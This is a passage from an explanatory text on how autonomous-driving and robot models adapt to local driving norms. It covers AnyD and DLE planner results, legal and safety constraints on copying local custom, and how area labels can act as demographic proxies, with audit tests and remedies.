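AnyD receives a camera image, the car's speed, a navigation command such as "turn right", and a region label g with a 1 for the current city and zeros for the others. It uses them in four steps:

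1. A learned table E turns the label into an embedding of 512 numbers, e = gᵀE.
2. An image network turns the picture into 512 channels, F, each of which responds to some visual pattern.
3. An attention module compares the embedding with the image and calculates how much each channel should count in this city.
4. A planner uses the reweighted channels and the speed to predict five positions over the next 2.5 seconds.

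The attention module has three parts, called heads. Each head h produces a list of channel weights, zₕ, and a number, αₕ, for how much the head itself counts:

F_city = Σₕ (αₕ zₕ) ⊗ F

The symbol ⊗ means that each channel is multiplied by its weight. In one test, the researchers gave the trained model the same image with different city labels. The model focused on the middle and right of the image with the Boston label and on the left with the Singapore label, which fits the side of the road people drive on in each city.

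The training loss has three terms:

Loss = L_copy + 0.001 L_command + 0.0001 L_city

L_copy measures how far the predicted positions are from where the driver went. The other two are contrastive losses, which train a model by comparing a correct match with incorrect ones, and are meant to help with uneven data. For example, the recordings had 20 cases of going forward for every 3 right turns, so the part of the planner that handles right turns had few examples.

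L_command compares the paths that the planner predicts for all commands with the path the driver took. Suppose the driver turned right, and the predicted paths for "right", "forward" and "left" are 1, 2 and 3 m away from the real one. With the scaling parameter set to 1, the loss is

−ln( e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻² + e⁻³) ) = 0.41

The loss falls as the "right" path gets closer to the real one and the others move away, so every recording helps train every command. L_city similarly makes the head weights α more alike for images from the same city and less alike for images from different cities. It separates two cities even if people drive the same way in both, which is nearly the opposite of partial pooling, but its small weight in the total loss limits the harm.

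### How much location helped AnyD

Zhu and colleagues report that AnyD beats older imitation models by over 14 percent, but most of that improvement is unrelated to location. The table shows the average displacement error (the mean distance in meters between predicted and actual positions) as the researchers added each component.

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Older imitation model | 1.32 |
| Older planner | 1.24 |
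| New planner without location | 1.16 |
| New planner with the city label concatenated | 1.14 |
| New planner with attention to the city | 1.09 |
| Full AnyD, with both contrastive losses | 1.05 |

The effect of location should be measured against the error without it, which was 1.16. Concatenating the location label reduced this error by less than 2 percent, and attention reduced it by 6 percent. The full model is about 9 percent better, but that figure includes the effect of the command loss, which doesn't use location. The gain from attention also depended on the number of heads. The error was 1.20 with one head, which is worse than without location, 1.13 with five, and 1.12 with seven.

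Even the 6 percent may not reflect local norms. Each city's images came from only one of three datasets, recorded by different companies with different vehicles. The city label therefore also carried information about the cameras, much as the hour stood in for the setting in the earlier library example. Zhu and colleagues attribute Miami's distinctive pattern of head weights to its tropical scenery.

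The results for individual cities support this doubt. If the improvement came mainly from norms, it should be largest in Singapore, the only city with left-hand traffic. But the full model's error there was only 0.07 m lower than that of the planner without location, the third-smallest improvement of the 11 cities. In Austin, the improvement was 0.22 m. TCP, an older model that doesn't use location, did slightly better than AnyD in Singapore (1.01 against 1.03) and Pittsburgh (1.09 against 1.12).

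An average over all driving is a weak test of whether a model has learned local norms, because a Pittsburgh left takes up only a few seconds of a long recording. Zhu and colleagues show a scene in which AnyD correctly yields to one, but this doesn't show how often it would do so. A better test would score only the moments when local rules or habits differ.

The closed-loop test comes closer to this. The researchers changed one simulated town to left-hand traffic and filled another with faster cars and jaywalking pedestrians. AnyD had a driving score of 0.50, compared with 0.36 for the older planner. The score combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions. The older planner also lacked AnyD's other improvements, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of location.

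AnyD was better than the older planner at learning new places without forgetting old ones. After further training on a mix that included Guangzhou in China, its error in the original cities went from 1.05 to 1.04, while the older planner's rose from 1.24 to 1.33. Performance in cities with little data improved with training on unlabeled YouTube videos, on which earlier versions of the model had marked the likely path. This reduced the error in Mountain View from 1.40 to 1.23. Adding more heads did not help cities with little data, possibly because the extra capacity led to overfitting.

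The researchers also divided cities into smaller regions by grouping location traces with similar traffic patterns. With three regions per city, which separated Miami's beach from its downtown, the error in Miami fell from 1.60 to 1.11. Both errors are higher than the 0.95 in the main test, so they are better evidence for the value of finer regions than for the best achievable accuracy.

### Separating shared skill from local convention

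More recent designs keep the general skill of driving fixed and adapt only a small part of the model to each location. *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the shared part a driving archetype. The method learns the archetype and a set of culture weights in one place, then replaces those weights with new ones fitted to a small amount of data from another. This resembles the earlier design in which contexts share features but each has its own weights.

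*Dynamically local-enhancement planner for large-scale autonomous driving* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents DLE, a planner that keeps location-specific information in the map. Before the car drives, an encoder compresses recorded trajectories from each location into a short summary of how traffic behaves there, which the developer adds to the map. On the road, the car looks up the summary for its location and combines it with the positions of nearby vehicles. One shared policy then chooses whether to accelerate, brake, change lanes or continue.

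The reward is the same everywhere. The car gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 50 for a collision or 10 for getting stuck, with small adjustments for progress, speed and time. It gets no reward for driving like the locals. The stored summary helps only because the car can use it to anticipate traffic, so DLE uses local habits mostly for prediction rather than imitation. The researchers hid the summary in half of the training cases so that the car could still drive where the map has none.

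They tested DLE in a simulator against policies that had no regional memory and against a mixture of experts similar in spirit to AnyD.

| Planner | Relative size | Reward | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLE | about 1 | 77.1 | 92.1% |
| One policy for all locations | 1 | 69.9 | 82.8% |
| One larger policy for all locations | 4 | 71.7 | 90.7% |
| Mixture of experts | 4 | 79.6 | 89.7% |

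DLE had the fewest collisions despite its small size. But the four "regions" were a highway, a roundabout, a left turn and a merge in one simulated town, each with its own style of traffic, so the location also identified the type of road. A test of local convention would need the same roundabout with two different styles of traffic.

It is also unclear how much the memory itself contributed. DLE has an extra training term that keeps the representation informative about future behavior. When that term had already been removed, also removing the regional memory lowered the reward from 73.7 to 70.6 but slightly raised the share of collision-free runs, from 89.3 to 90.2 percent.

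Another result suggests the summaries capture more than convention. Deng and colleagues measured how distinct traffic was in several sets of recordings, on a scale where values above 1 indicate a real difference. A freeway in Los Angeles scored 42 against German highways but 111 against another Californian freeway. Californian drivers surely don't differ more from each other than from Germans, so the measure probably reflects congestion and road layout too. This hardly matters for prediction, since a car has to account for congestion as well, but it would be a problem if a developer interpreted the summary as a local norm.

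In a road test in an industrial district, a safety driver had to take over seven times with a planner that lacked regional information and once with DLE. Based on the distances per takeover, each planner drove only about 4.2 km, or two laps of the longer test loop, so the difference is promising but very imprecise.

Deng and colleagues describe two cases in detail that show how prediction helps. Near the entrance to an industrial park, where vehicles often cut in, DLE slowed gently in advance, while the other planner braked hard. On a stretch where illegally parked vehicles often block the lane, DLE used this pattern to change lanes early, but did not imitate the illegal parking.

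### What companies vary by place

At the CES trade show in 2020, Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, proposed teaching cars to drive in a way that suits their surroundings, giving Tel Aviv as an example. EFTM's *Intel hitting the road with Mobileye* (2020) illustrates the need with Las Vegas taxi drivers, who cut in front of automated taxis in heavy traffic because the automated taxis stopped every time.

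*Being good at driving*, a paper by Waymo researchers, defines good driving by what road users expect of each other, including where safety is not at stake. This gives developers a standard for judging a local profile, but it doesn't specify a following gap or a merging rule for any city. Deng and colleagues cite Waymo's safety reports as evidence of how much retraining and validation a new metropolitan area requires. That work could include adapting the cars' driving style to the area, but it could just as well consist of mapping and testing.

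Ford's trial in Europe is a clearer case of a boundary that changes a car's behavior. Ford Authority's *Future Ford Vehicles Could Get Geofencing Restriction System* (2023) dates the trial's launch to May 2022. According to PYMNTS's *OEMs Aim to Replace Speed Signs with Geofencing Technology*, the local speed limit flashes on the dashboard when the car enters a zone, and the car slows down to match it. The system changes which legal limit the car follows rather than a learned driving habit, and Ford needs no driving demonstrations to do this.

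### Limits that regulators set by place

Regulators mostly control where a car may drive, rather than how it should adapt to local custom. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, as the first global regulation for approving automated driving systems. The regulation covers vehicles with a limited operational design domain, and for motorway driving it uses driver models to decide which accidents the system should be able to avoid. The UN's 2026 regulation on automated driving also relies on the operational design domain.

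This domain is a kind of context variable with two values, permitted and not permitted. It can include conditions other than geography. A company might declare that its cars drive only in certain districts, in daylight and without snow, and the cars then have to recognize when any of these conditions no longer holds.

Emergency officials in California can also issue geofencing directives at short notice to keep automated vehicles out of an area, such as the streets around a fire. A profile that a company updates every few months won't include these directives in time, so the car needs to receive them live and let them override its stored profile.

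A boundary can also follow a type of road instead of a line around a city. For example, a regulator could bar driverless cars from freeways but still allow them on city streets. Construction can also close part of a road for a few days. A better profile of local driving habits would not help a car there, because the car has to recognize that it is temporarily not permitted to use that part of the road.

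### Arguments for and against copying local custom

Weast and colleagues argue that people's acceptance of automated cars depends on whether the cars match the local driving style, since people worry that they drive like "brainless robots" and not like the drivers around them. Predictability is a stronger reason to match local style. If drivers in a city usually merge into a two-second gap, a car that waits for a five-second gap may surprise the drivers behind it, who expect it to go.

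Another argument is based on fairness. ERCIM News' *Cultural contexts in AI design* calls culturally adaptive vehicles an ethical imperative, because safety technology designed around one country's roads may work less well elsewhere. This is a convincing reason for vehicles to recognize and predict local behavior, but a less convincing reason for them to copy it, because people in a city with dangerous traffic don't benefit from more cars that drive dangerously.

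The main argument against making cars drive like locals is that they could learn unsafe behavior from the people they observe. The engineers who want such cars accept this, and Weast and colleagues add their safety model to prevent it. Recordings also can't show whether drivers who tailgate wish everyone kept more distance.

Copying can also preserve a habit that would otherwise disappear. Mobileye's design collects data from automated vehicles as well as human drivers. If many cars on a road already follow a profile, the next profile will be based partly on their behavior, and the habit will look more popular than it is. Developers can avoid this by excluding automated vehicles from the data they use to estimate habits.

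Someone also has to decide which customs to include in a profile. In *Can driverless cars grasp the language of driving?*, Soudi, a sociolinguist at the University of Pittsburgh, asks who gets to put the algorithm in the machine and how it assigns values to social cues. He recalls an encounter with a self-driving car that politely did not honk, while the person inside gave a displeased look. A honk can be a greeting in one place and an insult in another, so counting honks doesn't show what they mean. Developers would have to ask local people, including pedestrians and cyclists, whose expectations are easy to miss in data from cars.

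### When custom and law conflict

These arguments support a rule that treats prediction and copying differently. The car should use everything it knows about local habits, including illegal ones, to predict what others will do. For its own behavior, habit should only decide among acts that are permitted, safe and legal:

maximize r(s, a) − c(s, a, z)

subject to three conditions:

- the car stays inside its operational design domain
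- the act is legal at this location
- c_safe(s, a) ≤ ε, with the same safety limit everywhere

Here c(s, a, z) is the learned cost of departing from local custom, and c_safe is a cost that designers set. The three conditions are constraints rather than penalties, so no custom can outweigh them, however common it is.

At a red light in New York City, the car waits even if the driver behind it honks. In San Francisco, it may turn after yielding, and the local profile can affect how promptly it turns. In Pittsburgh, a car going straight watches for an oncoming driver who is about to turn left, and lets that driver go if necessary. When the car is the one turning left, it waits for oncoming traffic to pass. If an oncoming driver stops and waves it through, it can turn once the way is clear, because that driver has given up the right of way.

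The rule is hardest to apply where obeying the law is risky. On a road where nearly everyone drives far above the speed limit, a car that keeps to the limit may be hit from behind. It can stay in the slowest lane and leave more room ahead so that it doesn't have to brake suddenly. If that isn't enough, the operator should remove the road from the car's operational design domain instead of training the car to speed.

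## When a context variable stands in for a demographic group

A vehicle that learns from local drivers also learns how they treat the people who live there. If most residents of an area share a race, an income level or a religion, the area label can give the model information about that attribute even when the attribute itself is not an input. The label is then a demographic proxy, a variable that affects the model's output because it predicts a protected attribute.

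### An example with two areas

Suppose a city has two areas with equal numbers of pedestrians. Group G makes up 80 percent of the pedestrians in the first area and 20 percent in the second. Drivers yield to 50 percent of waiting pedestrians in the first area and 80 percent in the second, and an automated vehicle copies the local rate. It then yields to members of G

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56% of the time

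and to everyone else

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 80% = 74% of the time.

The vehicle has no data on anyone's group and treats everyone within an area alike. The 18-point gap arises because members of G are 60 percentage points more likely to be in the first area, where drivers yield 30 points less often (0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18).

Speed limits might explain part of it. Suppose each area has streets with limits of 25 and 40 mph, and the vehicle copies the local rate on each kind of street.

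| | First area | Second area |
|---|---|---|
| Share of crossings on 25 mph streets | 25% | 75% |
| Yielding on 25 mph streets | 80% | 90% |
| Share of crossings on 40 mph streets | 75% | 25% |
| Yielding on 40 mph streets | 40% | 50% |
| Yielding overall | 50% | 80% |

If G's share of pedestrians in each area is the same on both kinds of street, the vehicle yields to 40.8 percent of G and 45.7 percent of others on the faster streets. On the slower streets, it yields to 84.3 percent of G and 89.2 percent of others. Comparing pedestrians on the same kind of street shrinks the gap from 18 points to 4.9.

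People may still disagree about whether speed limits justify the remaining difference. A car at 40 mph needs more distance to stop than a slower one, whoever is crossing. But if the city ran its fast roads through the first area because residents had too little influence to object, a difference based on speed limits perpetuates an older disadvantage.

### Three definitions

Researchers disagree about whether a variable counts as a proxy whenever it predicts the group and affects the output, or only when it affects the output *because* it predicts the group.

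Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, require only association and influence. They measure the association between a variable X and the group G as

d(X, G) = 1 − [H(X|G) + H(G|X)] / H(X, G)

Here H(X|G) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, that remains when G is known, and H(X, G) is the uncertainty about both together. The measure is 0 if X and G are independent and 1 if each determines the other. It is 0.16 for the two areas, and would be 0.55 if G made up 95 percent of one and 5 percent of the other.

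Influence is the probability that the output changes when X is replaced with its value from another randomly chosen case. A randomly chosen pedestrian is in the other area half of the time, and changing the area alters 30 percent of the vehicle's decisions, so the influence here is 0.15. An analyst sets a minimum for both numbers.

The association is strong only if each variable predicts the other, so a precise location can reveal the group and still have a weak association with it. Suppose a city has 1,024 equally busy blocks, half with only members of G and half with none. Knowing the block reveals the group, but knowing the group still leaves 512 possible blocks, so the association is only 0.1. Datta and colleagues therefore also examine calculations inside the model. If the model sorts the blocks into "low yielding" and "high yielding", and this division matches the groups, the sorted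 category has an association of 1 with the group.

A proxy use can be acceptable under this definition. Datta and colleagues leave it to people to judge whether a given use is, and they represent that judgment as an "oracle" that accepts or rejects each case.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, build the judgment into a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A proxy is a variable that the protected attribute influences and that people judge should not affect the prediction. A resolving variable is also influenced by the attribute, but in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. Their example is college admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. Someone who accepts this explanation treats the choice of department as a resolving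 variable.

A model's output R shows no proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′

The expression do(P = p) means that someone sets the proxy to p, which is different from selecting the cases where it already has that value.

The graph does not determine how to treat a variable that nobody has classified as resolving or as a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues describe two viewpoints. To a skeptic, any influence of the protected attribute on the output is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable. To someone with the benevolent viewpoint, any influence is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. If the speed limit is resolving and the area is unclassified, the skeptic objects to the gap that remains between G and others on the same kind of street, and someone with the benevolent viewpoint does not.

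The third definition comes from law. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, start from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected class. Such a practice is proxy discrimination, intentional or not, only if it is useful at least partly because of that disparate impact.

They imagine a life insurer whose algorithm charges more to members of a Facebook group that promotes African Americans' access to genetic testing for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of cancer. Membership would be a proxy for genetic risk, because it would probably stop predicting claims if the insurer knew each applicant's genes. Even if the higher prices mostly affected African Americans, membership would probably not be a proxy for race, because membership would still predict claims among applicants of the same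 race.

### Where the definitions disagree

The yielding rates of 50 and 80 percent could have two quite different explanations.

| | Yielding to G | Yielding to others |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1, first area | 50% | 50% |
| Explanation 1, second area | 80% | 80% |
| Explanation 2, both areas | 40% | 90% |

Drivers in one area may yield less often because they yield less to everyone, or because drivers everywhere yield less to demographic group G and more of the people crossing in that area belong to G. A vehicle that learns only the average for each area behaves identically in both cases.

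Datta and colleagues would find proxy use in both cases if the area passes the chosen minimums. Prince and Schwarcz would find proxy discrimination only in the second case, where the area would have no predictive value once the model included each pedestrian's group. Kilbertus and colleagues' answer would depend on whether people classify the area as a proxy.

Under the second explanation, the vehicle treats members of G better than human drivers do, yielding to 56 percent of them instead of 40 percent. But it yields to only 50 percent of the other pedestrians in the first area, compared with 90 percent for human drivers, because averaging by area extends the discrimination against G to their neighbors.

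Recording each pedestrian's group would distinguish the two explanations, but more data does not always help. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two causal graphs can produce exactly the same data even when only one involves discrimination that no resolving variable explains. A researcher needs some knowledge of how the data were generated to choose between such graphs.

In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) puts the definitions into a common framework and concludes that the term covers several related concerns and has no single correct definition. For a norm model, it makes sense to use the broad definition to find variables to examine and the narrow one to decide what went wrong. A developer who looks only for proxies in the narrow sense could miss the 18-point gap in the first explanation, which is as bad for the pedestrians as a gap caused by a narrow-sense proxy.

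This ambiguity also affects deployed systems such as ride-hailing pricing. *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets* (2024) cites Pandey and Caliskan's finding that fares were higher in Chicago neighborhoods with larger non-white populations. The pricing algorithm might be responding to local supply and demand, or to something that matters only because it predicts who lives there. A difference in average fares between neighborhoods is evidence of disparate impact, but it can't show which explanation is right.

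### Drivers who treat pedestrians differently

Demographic information can enter a norm model in at least four ways, most directly when the people in the demonstrations treat some groups worse than others.

The best evidence comes from field experiments, because researchers decide who crosses the road. In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014) sent three Black and three white men to a crosswalk without signals in Portland, Oregon. The men were in their twenties, had similar builds and wore the same clothes. Each waited at the curb until a driver yielded. The analysis covers 88 crossings.

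| | Black pedestrians | White pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cars that passed first | 2.02 | 0.98 |
| Average wait | 9.8 s | 7.4 s |
| First car stopped | 48.8% | 55.6% |
| Two or more cars passed | 45.2% | 22.2% |

The difference was not statistically significant for the first car, but it was for the other three. The gap was larger among later drivers, possibly because they copied the car ahead. If they did, a norm model that treats every driver as an independent demonstration would count the first driver's bias several times.

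Each group had only three men, so some of the difference could be due to the individuals, and the analysis treats repeated crossings by the same man as independent. The experiment took place at a single crosswalk, so it is good evidence that race matters when the location is constant, but it did not measure differences between neighborhoods.

Drivers who stop may still treat pedestrians differently by race. According to NITC, the transportation research institute that funded the experiment, later work found that cars were more likely to stop past the stop line when the pedestrian was Black. A model trained only on whether drivers yield would not capture this difference, but one trained on where they stop could reproduce it.

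*Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017) compared how drivers responded to a Black woman and a white woman crossing multilane roads in a high-income and a low-income part of Las Vegas. The first car in the nearest lane yielded 51.5 percent of the time at the high-income crosswalk and 70.7 percent at the low-income one, so a vehicle that copied these rates would yield more often in the poorer area. At the high-income crosswalk, significantly more cars drove through while the Black woman was in the roadway than while the white woman was.

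The speed limit could explain much of the difference between the neighborhoods. It was 45 mph at the high-income site and 35 mph at the other, according to Insurance Journal's *Black Pedestrians at Higher Risk Than Whites at Crosswalks* (2017). With one crosswalk per neighborhood, no analysis can separate the effects of income and speed. Denning's *The Role of Race—and Brain Science—in Pedestrian Fatalities* adds that the racial gap appeared in the high-income area, while pedestrian crashes are disproportionately in low-income and high-minority neighborhoods. The result therefore doesn't explain where those crashes happen.

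An area's yielding rate also depends on who drives through it. Coughenour, Abelar and colleagues (2020), in *Estimated Car Cost as a Predictor of Driver Yielding Behaviors for Pedestrians*, observed 461 cars, which yielded to 31 percent of white and 25 percent of non-white pedestrians. The odds of yielding fell by 3 percent for each additional $1,000 of estimated car value. If that pattern holds over a wide range, a car worth $20,000 more has about 46 percent lower odds of yielding. Commuters in expensive cars could lower the rate on a road through a poor district, and a model would attribute their behavior to the district.

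Video gives larger samples of ordinary crossings. In *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, Haddad, Podnar and colleagues analyzed 2,767 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at two intersections in Austin, Texas. Drivers failed to yield to 12.5 percent of pedestrians with light skin, 16.2 percent with medium skin and 16.9 percent with dark skin. They failed to yield to 39.7 percent of people with visible signs of housing insecurity, such as a shopping cart full of belongings, and 12.7 percent of everyone else.

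That last figure comes from only about 58 encounters, and annotators had to judge skin tone and housing insecurity from video. How pedestrians crossed also mattered. Drivers failed to yield to 34.8 percent of pedestrians who crossed against the rules, and pedestrians with dark skin crossed this way somewhat more often than those with light skin. But drivers were still less likely to yield to Black and Brown pedestrians in a statistical model that accounted for such crossings. In a poster on the same data, Beliveau, Haddad and colleagues warn that AI systems trained on biased data could encode existing disparities.

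Given these studies, recordings of American drivers probably contain some racial bias. The studies provide much weaker evidence that drivers yield less in neighborhoods with more minority residents, which is the pattern the area label captures in the invented example.

### Settings inferred from people's appearance

A robot that must recognize its setting may use the people in the picture as evidence. Suppose 90 percent of the training images of prayer show women in headscarves, compared with 10 percent of the images of parties. If both settings are otherwise equally likely, a headscarf raises the estimated probability of prayer from 50 to 90 percent. The robot might whisper at a Muslim woman's birthday party, or ask her guests to be quiet.

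In this case the error comes from recognizing the setting, and it can happen even when the demonstrations are fair and the norms for prayer and parties are both correct. Clothes are reasonable evidence of the setting when people choose them for the occasion, as with dark clothes at a funeral, but not when they wear them everywhere. Furniture, signs and a booking calendar are safer clues.

### Data borrowed from similar areas

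Partial pooling can turn an area's demographics into a direct cause of the model's output. If a developer uses G's share of the population, u, as a group-level predictor, the two areas in the example give

expected yielding rate = 90% − 50% × u

Now consider two new areas where G makes up 60 and 20 percent of the population. Four drivers have been recorded in each, and all of them yielded. If the local data gets a weight of 0.2, as with the four café visitors in the earlier example, the estimates are

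- 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68% in the area where G makes up 60 percent
- 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 80% = 84% in the area where G makes up 20 percent

The evidence from the two areas is identical, so the 16-point difference comes entirely from the census. This could well count as proxy discrimination under all three definitions, and the effect is largest in the areas with the least data.

The share of G might predict yielding only because areas with more members of G have faster roads. Prince and Schwarcz describe a similar problem in hiring. If a job requires tall people and an algorithm lacks data on height, it may use television habits as a proxy for sex, which predicts height. They call this indirect proxy discrimination, and it does not occur if the algorithm has data on height. Adding speed limits to the norm model could make the census variable redundant in the same way. If drivers respond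 to race itself, no other variable can explain away the correlation, and more data only helps the model find better proxies for race.

Using country as a stand-in for culture has a similar effect, because the estimate for a religious minority then comes mostly from the majority.

### Complaints and police records

A city could also try to learn local norms from noise complaints or police reports, but these records depend on who complains and where officers are, as well as on what people find unacceptable. Suppose 100 loud gatherings take place in each of two areas, and officers record 30 in the first and 10 in the second because they patrol the first more. A model that treats each record as evidence of a norm against noise would infer a stricter norm in the first area. A security robot using this model would intervene there more often, and if its reports became training data, the difference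 between the inferred norms would grow.

According to GPS data in *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police* (2025), officers tend to be present for longer where more of the residents are Black, Hispanic or Asian. This holds in comparisons between cities and in comparisons of neighborhoods in the same city. Some of this disparity could reflect differences in crime or calls for help. Whatever the cause, it matters for a norm model because the same behavior is more likely to enter the records in some neighborhoods than in others.

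Officers' behavior when they are present also varies. Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or prejudice?*, analyzed three million stops in New York City over five years, focusing on people whom officers suspected of carrying an illegal weapon. They estimated the probability of finding a weapon in each of these stops from what was known beforehand. The probability was below 1 percent in more than 40 percent of cases, and Black and Hispanic people were overrepresented in these low-probability stops.

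Location explained part of this disparity. Officers stopped people of any race on weaker evidence in high-crime, mostly minority areas, particularly in public housing. But they also stopped Black and Hispanic people on weaker evidence than white people in similar circumstances. Giving the location to a model trained on such records would therefore not remove the racial disparity, and it would teach the model the lower standard of evidence that officers apply in some neighborhoods.

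### Norms people hold and habits that harm them

Some context variables predict a protected attribute and should still affect what a robot does. Being in a mosque predicts a person's religion, but a robot that guides visitors there should still ask them to take off their shoes. Datta and colleagues would count this as proxy use, though their human judges would presumably accept it. It is harmless under Prince and Schwarcz's test because the rule applies to every visitor, so being in a mosque still predicts what people do with their shoes when their religion is also an input to the model. It would be different if the robot used the religion of a neighborhood's residents as z and asked people to take off their shoes in every shop there.

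Being in a care home predicts a person's age, but the norm of quiet there doesn't depend on age. People there may be resting or ill, which is also why a ward of young patients needs quiet. However, if staff in the recordings speak to all residents as if they were children, a robot could learn to do the same, and it would then be treating people according to their age.

Drivers' lower rate of yielding to pedestrians in a poor district is harder to defend as a norm. Under the definition Malle and colleagues use, a behavior is a norm only if people demand it of each other, and hardly anyone demands that drivers keep going when a pedestrian is waiting.

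These cases suggest a distinction between a norm that the people present hold and a habit of treating those people worse.

| Case | Do the people who bear the cost endorse it? | Does it apply to everyone there? |
|---|---|---|
| Shoes off in a mosque | yes | yes |
| Quiet in a care home | usually | yes |
| Less yielding in a poor district | probably not | possibly |

The second question isn't enough by itself, because drivers who don't yield to anyone in the district may still put its residents at a disadvantage.

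The distinction has weaknesses. People can get used to bad treatment, so pedestrians in the poor district may say that nobody should expect cars to stop. A survey should therefore ask what drivers ought to do separately from what they will do. "The people present" may also disagree with each other. For example, a congregation may seat men and women separately while some of the women object, and the staff of the care home may want quiet while the residents would prefer music.

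People can also sincerely hold a norm that harms others. Residents of a wealthy suburb might expect security guards to question strangers, and a survey of those residents would confirm that they hold this norm. This is why the first question is about the people the norm harms, in this case the strangers.

Finally, the same act can reflect both a norm and a discriminatory habit. Oregon law did not require drivers to stop for the men in the Portland experiment, who were still at the curb, so the drivers who stopped were being courteous. Courtesy to pedestrians is a real norm there, but drivers did not extend it equally. A developer can't separate the norm from the habit using recordings alone, and has to ask people or compare how drivers treat different groups at the same place.

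### Testing a model for proxies

An auditor can start by checking whether z reveals the group, by training a second model to predict group membership from the context variables and comparing its accuracy with guessing. In the two-area example, predicting the group from the area is right 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Finer labels usually reveal more, so AnyD's smaller regions within cities would need this check more than its city labels do.

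The auditor should run the same test on the model's embeddings and other intermediate results, since a proxy may appear only there. The test requires data on people's group membership, which the norm model itself doesn't need. A high score shows only that the model could use z as a proxy. Tschantz warns that so many features partly predict a protected attribute that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and label nearly any of them a proxy.

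Another test is to give the model the same recording twice, changing only the area label z. On a 40 mph street in the example, the probability of yielding changes from 40 to 50 percent, so the label has a direct effect of 10 percentage points. If the auditor also changes the mix of speed limits to match each area, the effect is 30 points. Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish these two versions of the test, and the smaller figure is relevant only if the speed limit is a resolving variable.

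Swapping the neighborhood label may not reveal that a model treats areas differently, because the model could ignore the label and recognize the neighborhood from the image. The auditor can also keep the place fixed and change the pedestrian's skin tone or clothes in the image. This would detect a robot that infers prayer from headscarves.

A third test measures the outcomes. Demographic disparity compares a group's share of the bad outcomes with its share of the good ones:

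DD = (G's share of failures to yield) − (G's share of yields)

Suppose 100 members of G and 100 other people cross in the example. The vehicle fails to yield to 70 of them, including 44 members of G, and yields to 130, including 56 members of G. The disparity is 62.9 − 43.1 = 19.8 points. Conditional demographic disparity repeats the calculation within each stratum i, such as a speed limit, and averages the results by the number of people in each:

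CDD = Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) DDᵢ

| Streets | G's share of failures to yield | G's share of yields | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mph | 67.0% | 62.4% | 4.6 points |
| 25 mph | 44.0% | 33.7% | 10.3 points |
| Average | | | 7.4 points |

The speed limit therefore accounts for more than half of the disparity. But this result depends heavily on the choice of strata. If the auditor compares people within each area instead, the disparity is zero, because the vehicle treats everyone in an area alike. Conditioning on area, the suspected proxy, hides the problem, so the auditor should condition only on variables that people have accepted as resolving.

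Equal outcomes don't prove a model is free of proxies either. Datta and colleagues imagine a bank that uses zip codes to offer loans to white applicants, but hides this by also offering them to people who have shown little interest and would probably decline. The offers are no longer associated with race, yet among people who want a loan, race still determines who gets an offer. An auditor comparing outcomes would miss this unless they separated applicants by interest, but could find it directly by inspecting the model's internal calculations.

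## Limiting demographic proxies and what it costs

A developer who finds that a context variable acts as a demographic proxy can remove it, make it coarser, replace it or limit what it can change. In the two-area example from the previous section, a vehicle that copies local drivers yields to 56 percent of pedestrians in group G and 74 percent of others. The table shows how several remedies would change these rates, assuming 100 pedestrians are waiting in each area.

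| Remedy | First area | Second area | Group G | Others | Failures to yield, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% | 56% | 74% | 70 |
| Drop location | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 70 |
| Coarser zones | 61.3% | 68.8% | 62.8% | 67.3% | 70 |
| Speed limit instead of area | 53.8% | 76.3% | 58.3% | 71.8% | 70 |
| Strong penalty on group differences | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 70 |
| Safety floor of 80% everywhere | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40 |
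| Safety floor for each speed limit | 60% | 80% | 64% | 76% | 60 |

The first four remedies change who bears the failures but leave the total at 70, because the model still fits the average behavior of the same drivers. A safety floor, which sets a minimum standard for every area, reduces the total.

### Dropping or coarsening location

If the developer removes the area label, the model learns one yielding rate, 65 percent, and the gap between the groups disappears. The main objection is that pedestrians in the second area are now worse off than with local drivers, because the vehicle fails to yield to 35 of every 100 instead of 20. Those pedestrians include members of G, who make up a fifth of the people there.

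Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, which means making a system more equal by treating the better-off group worse when helping others does not require it. Worse treatment is unnecessary here because the vehicle could yield more often in the first area without changing how it drives in the second.

Coarsening keeps some local information. Suppose the developer draws two larger zones, each containing three quarters of one area and a quarter of the other. The yielding rate is 57.5 percent in the first zone and 72.5 percent in the second, and G makes up 65 percent of pedestrians in the first and 35 percent in the second. The gap is 0.30 × 15 = 4.5 points, a quarter of the original 18, because mixing halves both the difference in G's share of pedestrians and the difference in yielding rates.

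Coarser zones limit demographic proxies only if their boundaries cut across the demographic ones. Merging two neighborhoods with similar residents and similar driving would change nothing. Coarse zones also fit local laws poorly, so a vehicle still needs exact boundaries for rules such as whether it may turn on red.

### When images and maps reveal the area

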